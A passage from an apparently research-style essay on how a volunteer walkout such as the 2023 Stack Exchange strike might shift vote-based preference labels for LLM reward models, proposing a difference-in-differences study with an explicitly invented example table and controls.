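The errors a walkout causes may not be random, though. If experienced voters leave, labels on close calls are the most likely to reverse, and they may reverse in a consistent direction, such as towards simpler answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes real disagreement as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

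Wu also tested this kind of concentration. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is the strongest experimental reason to think a modest number of changed labels could matter. But Wu reversed every label in the closest 30%, whereas a walkout would reverse only some. In the earlier example with experienced voters, even a close pair kept its original winner about half the time after half of those voters left.

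Developers might not notice the damage. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to choose the best, and scored the choices with an undamaged one. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Yet the scores that the damaged models gave their choices kept rising as there were more responses to choose from. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

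A change in the mix of judges is harder to filter out than random mistakes. *PrefMoE* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks and raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of pairs the same. One existing method got much worse, two got somewhat worse, and the paper's own method barely changed. One of the methods that got worse was designed to remove wrong labels, but it helped little because the annotators had real differences in preference.

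A walkout would usually leave fewer voters, and perhaps more similar ones, which is the opposite of what that experiment did. The remaining votes might then be easier to predict, so a reward model trained after the walkout could score higher on a test made from those votes even if it had learned a narrower idea of a good answer. Testing each model only on votes from its own period could therefore give a misleading result.

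### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by training separate reward models on votes from before and after a dispute, in communities it affected and communities it didn't. Each model would then score pairs from both periods. All the models should start from the same language model and use the same number of pairs and the same settings. Researchers should repeat the training several times because results vary by chance.

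Let E(x, y) be the share of pairs that a model gets wrong when it is trained on period x and tested on new pairs from period y. The cost of training on the wrong period is:

P = ½ × {[E(before, after) − E(after, after)] + [E(after, before) − E(before, before)]}

Each subtraction compares two models on the same test, so it doesn't matter if one period's pairs are harder to judge. The difference-in-differences estimate is P in the affected communities minus P in the unaffected ones. The error rates in the table are invented.

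| Trained on | Tested on | Error in affected communities | Error in unaffected communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 31% | 31% |
| After | Before | 35% | 33% |
| After | After | 32% | 32% |
| Before | After | 36% | 34% |

Training on data from the wrong period lowers performance by 4 percentage points in the affected communities and by 2 in the unaffected ones, where the drop reflects ordinary drift in what people vote for. The 2-point difference is the estimated effect of the dispute.

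The Stack Exchange strike is the best candidate for study, because participation varied by site and Stack Exchange, unlike Reddit, publishes the date of each vote. Researchers could compare April and May 2023 with June and July, when many strikers stopped voting.

Several other things changed at about the same time, and each needs a control:

| Factor | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
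| Topic | People ask about different subjects in each period | Match questions by subject tag |
| Post age | Older answers have had longer to collect votes | Count only votes from an answer's first two weeks, and leave out answers posted in the last two weeks of May |
| Vote totals | Fewer votes make labels less reliable even if tastes stay the same | Match pairs by number of votes and size of lead |
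| Machine-written text | The policy of 29 May let more AI answers stay up | Repeat the analysis without suspected AI answers |
| ChatGPT's release | It drew people away from some sites more than others | Use only periods after the release, and compare sites that ChatGPT affected about equally |

The control for machine-written text is the weakest, because detectors often misclassify individual answers. If excluding suspected AI answers changed the result a lot, researchers could not confidently attribute the result to the voters. They would also need to analyze Stack Overflow separately, because no unaffected site is close to it in size or in how much activity it lost to ChatGPT.

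Researchers could also check for ChatGPT's influence by pretending that the strike began on 1 April 2023 and comparing February and March with April and May. ChatGPT was spreading throughout those months, but nobody was on strike. If the sites that later joined the strike already had a larger P than the others, something other than the strike caused the difference.

It would also help to separate the effect of the voters from the effect of the text. For answers posted long before the strike, researchers could make one set of labels from votes cast just before it and another from votes cast during it. Because the answers would be identical, any difference between the two sets would have to come from the votes, not from new spam or missing experts' answers. The order in which the site displayed the answers could still influence the votes.

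### What would count as an effect

A positive estimate would support an effect if it were clearly larger than the one from the false start date. It should also be larger on sites where more moderators and experienced users took part. A positive estimate alone would show that voting had changed, but not that it had got worse. To find out which votes were better, researchers would need an independent standard, such as whether the code in an answer runs, or the judgement of specialists who don't know when the votes were cast.

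An estimate near zero would be evidence against an effect only if it was precise. A result compatible with anything from a 3-point improvement to a 3-point decline would not settle whether there was one. With 10,000 independent test pairs and an error rate of 32%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about half a percentage point, and P combines four such rates. Sites also differ, so the number of sites limits the precision no matter how many pairs each supplies.

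A clear effect on these reward models would not show whether chatbot users would notice a difference, because every pair in the experiment comes from votes. A follow-up could take a mixed training set like Alibaba's and change only the vote-based pairs, using votes from before the dispute in one version and from after it in the other. Researchers would train a reward model on each version, use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and ask specialists to compare the two language models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. If the specialists could not tell them apart when votes supplied 7% of the pairs, the researchers could raise the share to 20%, 50% and 95% to find where a difference appears.
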